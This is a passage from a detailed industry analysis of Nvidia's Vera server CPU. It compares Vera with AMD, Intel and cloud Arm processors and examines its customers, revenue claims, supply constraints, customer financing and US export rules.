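Memory capacity, which often limits how many coding agents fit on a machine, also favors AMD. A Venice chip supports up to 8 TB of memory, or 16 GB for each of its 512 threads. Vera's 1.5 TB comes to less than 9 GB per thread.

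The racks the companies offer differ from AMD's 100 kW model. AMD's new Helion racks hold up to 73,728 threads, which would take 144 of the 256-core chips. Together, those chips have 36,864 cores and are rated at 86 kW. Nvidia's rack has 22,528 cores, and its CPUs are rated at 115 kW. Based on AMD's SPEC figure of 2.24, the Helion rack would do about 26% more work with three quarters of the CPU power, not counting memory. That is a considerable advantage, though much smaller than 3.30 times.

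Nvidia's best answer is that a faster CPU can justify its price by keeping expensive GPUs busy. Shrout argues that the CPU's cost then becomes a "rounding error", and that buyers will compare the output of the whole AI system instead of the price per core. This argument holds only where slow CPUs leave GPUs idle, so it is less convincing for a rack of sandboxes in a busy shared service.

### What buyers can choose instead

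| Processor | Cores | Threads | Rated power | Peak memory bandwidth | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Vera | 88 | 176 | 450 W | 1,229 GB/s | In racks and from Oracle's cloud |
| AMD Epyc 9965 | 192 | 384 | 500 W | 614 GB/s | On sale since 2024 |
| AMD Epyc 9996 (Venice) | 256 | 512 | 600 W | 1,638 GB/s | Shipping since November |
| Intel Xeon 6980P | 128 | 256 | 500 W | 845 GB/s | On sale since 2024 |
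| Intel Xeon 6990E+ | 288 | 288 | 450 W | 768 GB/s | Launched in June |
| Intel Diamond Rapids | Up to 256 | Up to 256 | Not announced | At least 1,024 GB/s | Due in 2027 |
| Amazon Graviton5 | 192 | 192 | Not published | Not published | For rent from Amazon only |

#### AMD's Venice

AMD announced general availability of the first Venice chips on November 10. Server makers are shipping systems with them, Microsoft has a Venice service in preview, and Oracle is preparing one. Meta, which has also ordered Vera, is testing Venice for large-scale deployment. OpenAI uses AMD's Epyc CPUs alongside its own AI chips.

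Venice removes some of Vera's memory advantages. With MRDIMMs, its memory bandwidth is a third higher than Vera's, although ordinary DDR5 modules limit it to about 1,024 GB/s, below Vera's. AMD has also enlarged the L3 cache. Tom's Hardware reports that each group of 32 cores in the 256-core Venice shares 128 MB, four times as much as a group of 16 in the Epyc 9965 and close to Vera's total of 164 MB.

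The 256-core model costs $14,904 in orders of at least a thousand, according to InfoCity's *AMD представила 2-нм процессоры EPYC 9006 на базе Zen 6* (2026). If a Vera costs $20,000, as SemiAnalysis's estimate suggests, Venice does about three times as much SPEC integer work as Vera per dollar spent on the processor. The Epyc 9965, at $11,988, does about twice as much as Vera. These ratios would shrink for complete servers, because both platforms also need expensive memory.

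AMD is also building the wide range of models that Nvidia has decided against. InfoCity lists versions with 64 to 192 cores and an 8-core chip for $700. AMD plans a smaller and cheaper platform, with 8 to 128 cores, for the first half of 2027. According to TechRadar's *Venice, de AMD, es el primer chip x86 para servidores*, a version with extra cache for simulation and other scientific work is due in the second half of that year. The AMD chip most like Vera will be Verano, the host CPU with low-power memory also due in 2027.

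#### Intel's Xeons

Intel does not appear to have published a direct comparison with Vera. It faces more immediate pressure from AMD, which took a record 46% of server CPU revenue in the first quarter of 2026, according to Mercury Research figures cited in *AMD begins production ramp of 256-core EPYC Venice* (Tom's Hardware, 2026).

Intel makes two kinds of server core, large P-cores for speed and small E-cores for density. The Xeon 6980P has 128 P-cores. The Xeon 6+ family, codenamed Clearwater Forest, has up to 288 E-cores and fits the sockets of existing Xeon 6 servers. Jacobs (2026) reports in *Intel launches Xeon 6+ Clearwater Forest with 288 E-cores on 18A node* that Intel claims about 30% more performance per thread than the Epyc 9965.

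That claim overstates Intel's advantage because it compares a whole E-core, which runs one thread, with half of an Epyc core, which runs two. For the full chips, the ratio would be 1.3 × 288 / 384, or 0.98, putting the Intel chip slightly behind. ServeTheHome likewise found that the top Xeon 6+ does not beat the 2024 Epyc in SPEC CPU 2026.

Intel's closest answer to the Vera rack is a Xeon 6+ rack that Foxconn is building. Futurum Group's *Can AMD EPYC Extend Its Lead Over Vera and Xeon* reports that Intel plans for it to reach 36,864 cores, as many as AMD's largest Helion rack, but with half as many threads. The firm also asks, reasonably, whether AMD chose the wrong Intel chip for its June model, which was meant to favor density but included the 128-core Xeon 6980P and not the 288-core part.

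Intel's closer competitor to Vera will be Diamond Rapids (Xeon 7), which has P-cores. Intel confirmed in June that it would launch in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel Xeon 7 ‘Diamond Rapids’ CPUs officially launching in 2027* (2026). Intel's promise of 50% more cores than Xeon 6 implied 192 cores at the time, but by August the maximum was 256, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel Xeon 7 'Diamond Rapids' comes with up to 256 P-cores*. The chip supports 16 channels of DDR5 at 8,000 million transfers per second, which gives 1,024 GB/s of memory bandwidth. Faster MRDIMMs could raise that to about 1.6 TB/s.

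It splits its cores across chiplets, whereas Vera has a single compute die. In *Diamond Rapids*, slides by Intel's Sistla show core chiplets with up to 16 cores each, so 256 cores need at least 16 chiplets. The memory controllers are in two central hubs. If Nvidia is right that crossing between chiplets reduces performance, this design should suffer from it, and independent tests of latency under load would show by how much.

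Intel has moved toward Nvidia's position in one respect. Diamond Rapids runs one thread per core, and Intel describes it as a chip for heavily loaded cloud servers that need high performance per thread, according to ServerNews' *Intel выпустит 192-ядерные процессоры Xeon Diamond Rapids на техпроцессе 18A-P*. But Intel plans to bring back two threads per core in the next generation, Coral Rapids, which ServerNews expects in 2028 or somewhat earlier.

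Buyers can't yet test any of this themselves. At the SC26 supercomputing conference in November, one of Intel's partners had a Diamond Rapids server running at its booth, but Intel did not exhibit the chip, according to *Intel Diamond Rapids shows signs of life in SC26 demo* (Roach, 2026).

#### Cloud companies' own chips

Amazon, Google and Microsoft design Arm server CPUs called Graviton, Axion and Cobalt. They don't sell these chips, so a company that builds its own data center can't buy them, but anyone can rent servers that use them. Customers have been able to rent Axion and Cobalt since 2024. Arm itself has begun to offer a finished server processor, the 300-watt AGI CPU.

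Shrout points out that the cloud companies designed their chips for the many-core economics that Nvidia rejects with Vera. The newest Graviton has 192 cores and, unlike Vera, runs one thread on each.

In July AMD compared a rented Graviton5 server with its own Epyc 9965, which has the same number of cores. The Epyc was 41% faster on a set of machine-learning jobs, 30% faster on a mix of databases, and four times as fast at searching a large collection for similar items. The Graviton5 beat Intel's Xeon 6980P by 40% and 31% in the first two tests but lost badly in the third. However, AMD tested the Xeon without the fast MRDIMMs it supports. AMD also didn't compare rental prices, which are often the reason to choose Graviton.

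The same study contains AMD's best test of agent work, but it did not include Vera. Engineers recorded the commands that agents issued in five kinds of session, including software development and document processing. They then replayed these commands on each server, adding sessions until total output stopped rising. A similar test that included Vera would settle much of the argument over core counts.

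The cloud companies' chips take a lot of ordinary cloud work that Vera might otherwise do, but they have also helped to bring Linux software to Arm, which benefits Nvidia. A customer can therefore rent the cheaper chip for most jobs and use Vera where a fast core matters.

### Nvidia's agreement with Intel

In September 2025, four months before Huang announced standalone sales of Vera, Nvidia agreed to buy $5 billion of Intel's shares at $23.28 each. Intel agreed to build custom x86 CPUs that Nvidia will put into its AI systems and sell to customers. The companies also planned PC chips that combine Intel's CPU cores with Nvidia's graphics. They gave no release dates.

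Ordinary Xeons connect to Nvidia's GPUs over PCIe, which is much slower than the NVLink-C2C connection that Grace and Vera use. Nvidia has therefore used its own Arm CPUs in its largest GPU racks, and customers who need x86 have had to settle for smaller servers with eight GPUs. Intel's custom CPUs will connect through NVLink, which should let Nvidia offer a large rack with x86 hosts.

Nvidia evidently does not expect every customer to move to Arm, however fast Vera is. But Huang said when he announced the agreement that Nvidia's Arm plans would continue, and the company has since launched Vera and begun to sell it separately. Since the custom x86 chips are for Nvidia's AI systems, they will compete mainly with Vera as a host CPU. Customers who want x86 servers without GPUs will still buy Xeon or Epyc chips.

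The agreement also makes Nvidia somewhat less dependent on a single supplier of CPU technology. Nvidia still licenses Vera's instruction set from Arm, which now sells a competing server processor. For the custom x86 chips, Nvidia will depend on Intel, which is also a competitor but one in which Nvidia owns shares.

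## Customers, revenue and supply

Nvidia has named dozens of companies interested in Vera, but by early December 2026 only Oracle had made standalone Vera servers generally available to rent. In May, Nvidia projected nearly $20 billion of CPU revenue for fiscal 2027, which ends in late January 2027. Its executives disagreed about whether that figure covered only standalone CPUs, and later results suggest that it also includes CPUs in GPU systems. Demand for server CPUs exceeded supply across the industry in 2026, so some buyers may have turned to Vera because they couldn't get enough Xeons or Epycs.

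### Who is buying

Nvidia's wording does not make clear which customers have ordered Vera. In its May 31 announcement, Nvidia says that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, ByteDance, CoreWeave and Oracle are "planning to adopt" the chip, but later lists the same six among customers "exploring" it. It also describes Anthropic more cautiously, as "evaluating" whether to add Vera. The announcement does not mention Alibaba, which Nvidia had named in March.

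| Customer | Furthest known step by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Rents out standalone Vera servers |
| CoreWeave | Advertises Vera servers and was preparing to rent them out in October |
| Meta | Has a contract for standalone Grace in production, with Vera to follow |
| Amazon (AWS) | Received a first server in August and plans standalone and host Veras |
| SpaceXAI | Received a server in May, with further shipments under way by August |
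| OpenAI | Received a server in May, and Nvidia called it an adopter in November |
| Anthropic | Received a server in May for evaluation |
| ByteDance | Planned in May to deploy Vera |
| Alibaba | Was working with Nvidia in March to deploy Vera |
| German Climate Computing Center (DKRZ) | Chose Vera for a supercomputer due in early 2028 |

Oracle's plan to buy hundreds of thousands of Veras is the largest publicly known. Even 200,000 would fill 781 of Nvidia's 256-CPU racks and cost about $7.8 billion at SemiAnalysis's estimate of $10 million per rack. Oracle hasn't said how many years the purchases will take.

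Amazon's plan is in some ways more impressive, because Amazon designs its own server CPU and could have used that instead. In Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), chief financial officer Colette Kress said Amazon would deploy another 2 million Nvidia GPUs by mid-2028, along with Vera CPUs, "some integrated with Rubin, others stand-alone". She did not say how many of each. The CPUs were part of a much larger GPU deal, so Amazon may not have chosen them purely on their merits.

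In May, SpaceXAI was still evaluating Vera for reinforcement learning and simulations. By August, Kress counted it among the "lead partners" already receiving shipments, which suggests that the evaluation went well. In November, according to AlphaSense's *NVIDIA Corp Earnings*, she named four adopters: CoreWeave, Meta, OpenAI and the software company Anyscale.

CoreWeave intends to use Vera for agents. In October, Gayton (2026) reported in *Nvidia and CoreWeave rethink agentic AI infrastructure* that the two companies were presenting the chip as a way to run more sandboxes and run them faster.

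A few customers have other uses in mind. DKRZ wants to simulate the global climate at kilometer scale with less energy than its current machine uses. TecAdmin reports that the French company Bull is building DKRZ's new machine, HLRE-5, which will run Vera CPUs alongside Grace Blackwell GPU systems. The New York Stock Exchange, which processes more than 1.1 trillion messages a day, is working with HPE and Redpanda to use Vera for some of that traffic. Its president spoke of expanding capacity with the chip, though Nvidia lists the exchange as a customer that is exploring Vera.

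Google and Microsoft are the most important companies missing from the standalone customers that Nvidia named in May and November. Both already run Rubin racks, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026), so they have Veras as host CPUs. But each also designs its own Arm server CPU. Liang (2026), in *Nvidia's Vera targets AI server growth, with CSP adoption the key test*, argues that Nvidia can't challenge Intel and AMD in servers unless the big cloud companies adopt Vera at scale. Of the three largest cloud companies, only Amazon has announced plans for the standalone version.

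### What the $20 billion includes

| Date | Speaker | Statement | CPUs covered, as worded |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 20 | Kress | Nearly $20 billion in "total CPU revenue" in fiscal 2027 | All |
| May 20 | Huang | The $20 billion is "for standalone CPU" | Standalone only |
| August 26 | Kress | Demand for about $20 billion in "total server CPUs" | All server CPUs |
| August 26 | Kress | CPU revenue to more than double in fiscal 2028 | Not specified |
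| November 17 | Kress | "Total CPU revenue" to more than double in fiscal 2028 | All |

The contradiction arose within a single call, Nvidia's *Q1 2027 Earnings Call* (2026). Kress gave the figure in her prepared remarks. The analyst Vivek Arya then asked whether it covered standalone Veras or also those sold with Rubin GPUs, and Huang answered twice that it was for standalone CPUs. He also described four uses of the chip: as a host for GPUs, as a standalone CPU, in storage systems and in security systems. Taken literally, his answer also excluded the storage and security systems, even though those don't need a GPU.

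Nvidia's later results make Huang's answer hard to believe as a revenue forecast. Grace brought in a little over $5 billion in the 12 months to July, and some of that was probably from Graces in GPU systems. Standalone Veras would have to earn roughly $15 billion to bring the year's total to $20 billion. Nearly all of that would have to come between August and January, because Nvidia had delivered only a handful of servers before the summer.

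Nvidia's reported revenue leaves little room for several billion dollars of standalone Vera sales. Its data center revenue was $89 billion in the second quarter, before Vera Rubin systems began shipping. In the third it was $107.6 billion, including nearly $20 billion from Vera Rubin, which leaves about $88 billion for everything else. If standalone Veras brought in several billion dollars of that, sales of older GPU systems and networking must have fallen by a similar amount. Yet Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) reports that sales of Blackwell Ultra, the previous GPU generation, were still growing. Nvidia expects its total revenue to rise by only $14 billion in the fourth quarter.

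The $20 billion is most likely the total for all of Nvidia's server CPUs, including those it sells inside GPU systems. Kress used the word "total" before Huang's answer and returned to it in August. She may have meant only Grace and Vera combined, without the host CPUs, but that would not explain how the sales could fit into two quarters.

In August she also described the $20 billion of CPUs as demand, whereas in May she had described it as revenue. Customers may well want $20 billion of standalone Veras, as Huang said, but Nvidia may be unable to deliver them all this year.

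The November forecast is clearer. It covers all CPUs and repeats what Kress said in August. If Nvidia reaches $20 billion this year, the forecast doubling would bring CPU revenue to more than $40 billion in fiscal 2028. Nvidia expects its total revenue to grow by about 75% that year, so it expects CPUs to grow faster than the rest of the business. Growth in standalone sales would explain the difference, since host CPU sales should rise roughly in line with GPU system sales.

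Vera Rubin systems brought in nearly $20 billion in the third quarter. This is separate from the CPU revenue figure of about the same size, which covers a year. Most of the Vera Rubin revenue presumably came from GPUs, but the two figures overlap if Nvidia counts the host Veras in those systems as CPU revenue.

### How large is that?

CPU sales of $20 billion are a small share of Nvidia's revenue. Nvidia reported revenue of $82 billion in the first quarter, $96.2 billion in the second and $115.8 billion in the third, and it forecasts about $130 billion for the fourth. The total for the year would be $424 billion, of which $20 billion is 4.7%. If revenue grew by 75% in fiscal 2028, it would reach $742 billion, and $40 billion of CPU sales would be 5.4% of that.

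Nvidia's projected CPU revenue is larger than the 2025 data center revenue of either Intel or AMD. Intel reported $16.9 billion for its data center and AI division, and AMD reported $16.6 billion for its data center division, which also sells GPUs.

That comparison favors Nvidia because Nvidia's figure is for a later year and probably includes host CPUs. A customer who orders one of Nvidia's GPU racks automatically gets Vera CPUs, and Nvidia decides how much of the rack's price to count as CPU revenue. Intel and AMD have to win most of their CPU sales separately.

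The most widely quoted market shares for server CPUs leave Nvidia out. Mercury Research's figures, for example, cover only x86 chips. They give AMD 46% of server revenue in the first quarter of 2026 and Intel the other 54%. At the end of 2025, AMD had about 41% of revenue but only 29% of units, because it sells more of the expensive chips.

If Mercury counted Nvidia, the gap between its revenue share and its unit share would probably be wider than AMD's. At $20,000 each, $20 billion in sales is only a million CPUs, and Nvidia has no cheap model like AMD's $700 Epyc to raise its unit count. It could therefore become one of the largest suppliers by revenue while most of the world's servers still run on x86. Kress's claims have become slightly more modest. In May she said Nvidia was on its way to becoming "the world-leading CPU supplier", and in August "one of the world's leading server CPU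 suppliers".

### The $200 billion market

Kress said in May that Vera opened a $200 billion market to Nvidia. The figure is a total addressable market, the amount all suppliers together could sell, not a forecast of Nvidia's own sales. She did not say which year it applied to or how Nvidia calculated it. It is about six times the combined 2025 revenue of Intel's and AMD's data center divisions, so reaching it would require a huge increase in the use of CPUs.

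Huang explained that about a billion people use computers and that billions of agents eventually will too. Each agent, he said, will need something like a PC to run its browser, compiler and other tools. He acknowledged that this was a rough estimate and invited listeners to choose their own number of agents.

With some further assumptions, the figure can be converted into a number of agents. If customers spent $200 billion a year on complete Vera racks at $39,000 per CPU, they would buy about 5.1 million CPUs, or 451 million cores, each year. If they replaced the machines every four years, they would have 1.8 billion cores in service, enough to run 1.8 billion agents at once with one sandbox per core. Agents that use a CPU only 40% of the time could share cores, so the same hardware could serve up to 4.5 billion.

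The estimate is consistent with Huang's "billions of agents" only if the agents are busy around the clock and their owners pay Nvidia's prices. Cheaper chips would do the same work for less money and make the market smaller. At AMD's list price, for example, a 256-core Venice costs about $58 per core, compared with $227 for a $20,000 Vera.

Huang himself gave another reason for doubt. In the same answer, he said Nvidia was working with software companies such as Cadence, Synopsys and Adobe to move "all of the world's tools" to GPUs, because agents have less patience than people. Each tool that moves needs less CPU time, which may be good for Nvidia as a whole but would shrink the market for Vera.

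Kress also called it a market Nvidia had "never addressed before". That is untrue of server CPUs in general, since Nvidia had already sold Grace, but it makes more sense if she meant the additional demand from agents. Tom's Hardware likewise thinks Nvidia is more interested in winning the new business that agents create than in taking existing customers from Intel and AMD. If so, the $200 billion depends much more on how quickly companies adopt agents than on whether they replace their Xeons.

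### What limits supply

Huang warned in May that Nvidia would probably be short of supply "throughout the entire life of Vera Rubin". When asked in August which part was the tightest, he said the entire supply chain was stretched, according to *Q2 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). Kress said in November that demand for CPUs far exceeded supply.

Vera depends on scarce supplies of processed silicon wafers, substrates and packaging. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips, processes the wafers. Other companies supply the substrates, the small boards on which the chips sit, and do some of the packaging that joins Vera's main die to its memory and I/O chiplets. IT Masters Mag's *Nvidia Q3 2027* reports that Nvidia is trying to expand the supply of all three. In November, Nvidia announced agreements with Kinsus and Samsung Electro-Mechanics for substrates and with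 SPIL for packaging.

Standalone customers also compete with Nvidia's GPU customers for the same chip. Nvidia sells two expensive GPUs with each Vera in a Rubin rack, while a standalone Vera brings in only the price of the chip and its server. If Nvidia ran short of Veras, it would have a strong reason to supply the GPU racks first. Kress says that Nvidia allocates products according to how ready customers are to use them, and that all customers pay the same prices. She didn't explain how Nvidia divides Veras between GPU racks and standalone systems.

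#### Memory

Vera's memory comes from the same industry that supplies phones. With the 768 GB that Nvidia recommends, one Vera uses as much LPDDR5X as 64 phones with 12 GB each, and a full rack uses the same amount as 16,384 of those phones. Memory makers can use their factories to produce other kinds of memory, including the stacked memory in GPUs, so Vera also competes with Nvidia's own GPUs for factory capacity.

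In August, Kress called memory prices "extreme" and said they would rise further in 2027. Nvidia has absorbed much of the increase on orders it had already accepted, so it expects its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, to fall from 74.8% in the third quarter to 71–72% in the fourth. New prices take effect in the first quarter of fiscal 2028, which begins on February 1, 2027. Nvidia hasn't announced which products will cost more, but Vera is an obvious candidate because it is sold with up to 1.5 TB of memory.

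#### The $390 billion of commitments

Nvidia has promised to buy $390 billion worth of components and manufacturing capacity, up from $279 billion three months earlier and $119 billion three months before that. It attributes the latest increase mainly to multiyear memory contracts. Tom's Hardware's figures for October and those in Nvidia's *Q2FY27 CFO Commentary* (2026) together show when the money is due.

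| Fiscal year | Commitments in July, $ billion | Commitments in October, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| Rest of 2027 | 92 | 69 |
| 2028 | 87 | 203 |
| 2029 | 88 | 92 |
| 2030 and later | 12 | 26 |
| Total | 279 | 390 |

Nvidia more than doubled its supply commitments for fiscal 2028 in a single quarter, to $203 billion. That is close to what its sales forecast requires, since revenue of $742 billion at a gross margin of 72–73% implies production costs of $200–208 billion. The comparison is approximate because some purchases will go into products sold the following year, but it suggests that Nvidia has secured enough supply to meet its forecast and would need more to meet the rest of the demand. Kress said in August that she expected supply to remain a bottleneck until at least the end of fiscal 2028.

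The commitments cover everything Nvidia makes, and the company hasn't disclosed how much is for CPUs. If demand for AI hardware fell, Nvidia would still have to pay its suppliers, and it could be left with parts it didn't need.

### The shortage of server CPUs

Vera came out during a general shortage of server CPUs. In February 2026, Reuters reported that Intel and AMD had warned customers in China of long waits, up to six months for some Xeons, and that Xeon prices there had generally risen by more than 10%. *Demand for data center CPUs has surged, and AI agents are responsible* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) attributes the rise to agents, which need more CPUs per GPU than chatbots do.

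The shortage makes Vera's early orders harder to interpret. A cloud company that needs 100,000 CPUs and can get only 60,000 Epycs may order 40,000 Veras even if it would have preferred all Epycs. Companies also tend to order from several suppliers during a shortage and later cancel what they don't need. Strong demand in 2026 therefore doesn't prove that customers prefer Vera's design. Their choices once Xeons and Epycs are plentiful will be better evidence.

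Customers who buy Vera out of necessity may stay with it. Moving software to Arm is mostly work done once, so a company that has rebuilt its container images and fixed its tests has much less reason to avoid Vera the next time. A long shortage could give Nvidia a lasting place in the market if it can deliver chips while its rivals can't, but its own supply is so tight that it can take only limited advantage.

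### Nvidia's money in its customers

Nvidia owns shares in several of the companies that are buying Vera or considering it. It invested another $2 billion in CoreWeave on the day Huang announced standalone sales. By August it had invested nearly $50 billion in the leading AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Tunguz (2026), a venture investor, puts Nvidia's total stake in AI startups and cloud companies that use its chips at $101 billion.

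Critics call this circular financing, because some of the money can come back to Nvidia as sales. Suppose CoreWeave spent the whole $2 billion on Vera racks at $10 million each. Nvidia would record $2 billion of revenue from 200 racks, though the cash had been its own. At its overall gross margin of about 75%, the racks would cost Nvidia $500 million to make, and it would still own the CoreWeave shares. (CoreWeave hasn't said that it used the money this way.)

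Nvidia also helps customers borrow. It guarantees smaller cloud companies a minimum income from part of a new data center, which makes banks more willing to lend. In return, it receives a share of the rental income above that minimum. These agreements came to $32 billion in October, though according to IT Masters Mag, Nvidia can reduce or drop some of them if the cloud company fails to raise the rest of the money or build on time. Other guarantees could cost Nvidia up to $118 billion, of which $105 billion is for a data center campus in Ohio that OpenAI will use.

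Kress acknowledged the criticism in August but said Nvidia disagreed. She argued that the AI developers have plenty of paying customers and lack only the long credit history that lenders want, and that if one of them failed, another customer could use the same hardware. This argument is reasonable if a single company fails, but weaker if demand falls generally, because there might be nobody else to take the machines.

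Kress expects roughly a quarter of Nvidia's business in fiscal 2028 to come from AI developers that rely on its financial support. That would be about $185 billion if revenue reaches $742 billion. Nvidia hasn't published a separate share for CPUs.

Orders from Amazon and Meta are better evidence that Vera is worth its price than orders from CoreWeave. Amazon and Meta can pay for hardware out of their own profits and have other CPUs to choose from. CoreWeave may be just as pleased with the chip, but it has a financial tie to Nvidia.

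### Export rules

ByteDance and Alibaba may not be able to buy Vera freely, because the United States restricts exports of powerful AI chips to China. The performance limits that the Commerce Department introduced in 2023 would not have caught the CPU. They score a chip roughly as

score = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

and use the highest result among the number formats the chip supports. At its top clock speed of about 3.3 GHz, Vera can do about 56 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, for a score of about 890. The main limit is 4,800, and even the strictest rule for smaller chips starts at 1,600. Nvidia's H100 GPU scores nearly 16,000.

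By that measure, a Vera without a GPU is an ordinary processor, while a Vera Rubin system is far over the limit. This helps explain why Nvidia was pitching the CPU to Chinese customers in June, as Reuters reported. The status of a complete rack of Vera CPUs is less certain, because separate rules limit the combined performance of large computers.

The Commerce Department released new controls in the week of November 17. Nvidia was still assessing them when it reported its results that week, so it was unclear whether they would affect a CPU sold without a GPU. According to NDTV Profit, Kress said only that the company expected to keep performing strongly because demand far exceeded supply.

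She is probably right that losing Chinese orders for Vera would do Nvidia little immediate harm. Nvidia already leaves Chinese data center computing revenue out of its forecasts, although it sold $2.4 billion of older Hopper GPU products there in the third quarter. As long as Nvidia can't make enough Veras to meet demand, it can sell Oracle or Amazon the chips that would have gone to ByteDance. A ban would cost it more once supply catches up with demand.

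China might block imports even if the United States approves the sales. In May, after the United States had approved some sales of Nvidia's H200 GPU to China, Kress said she didn't know whether China would let the chips in.
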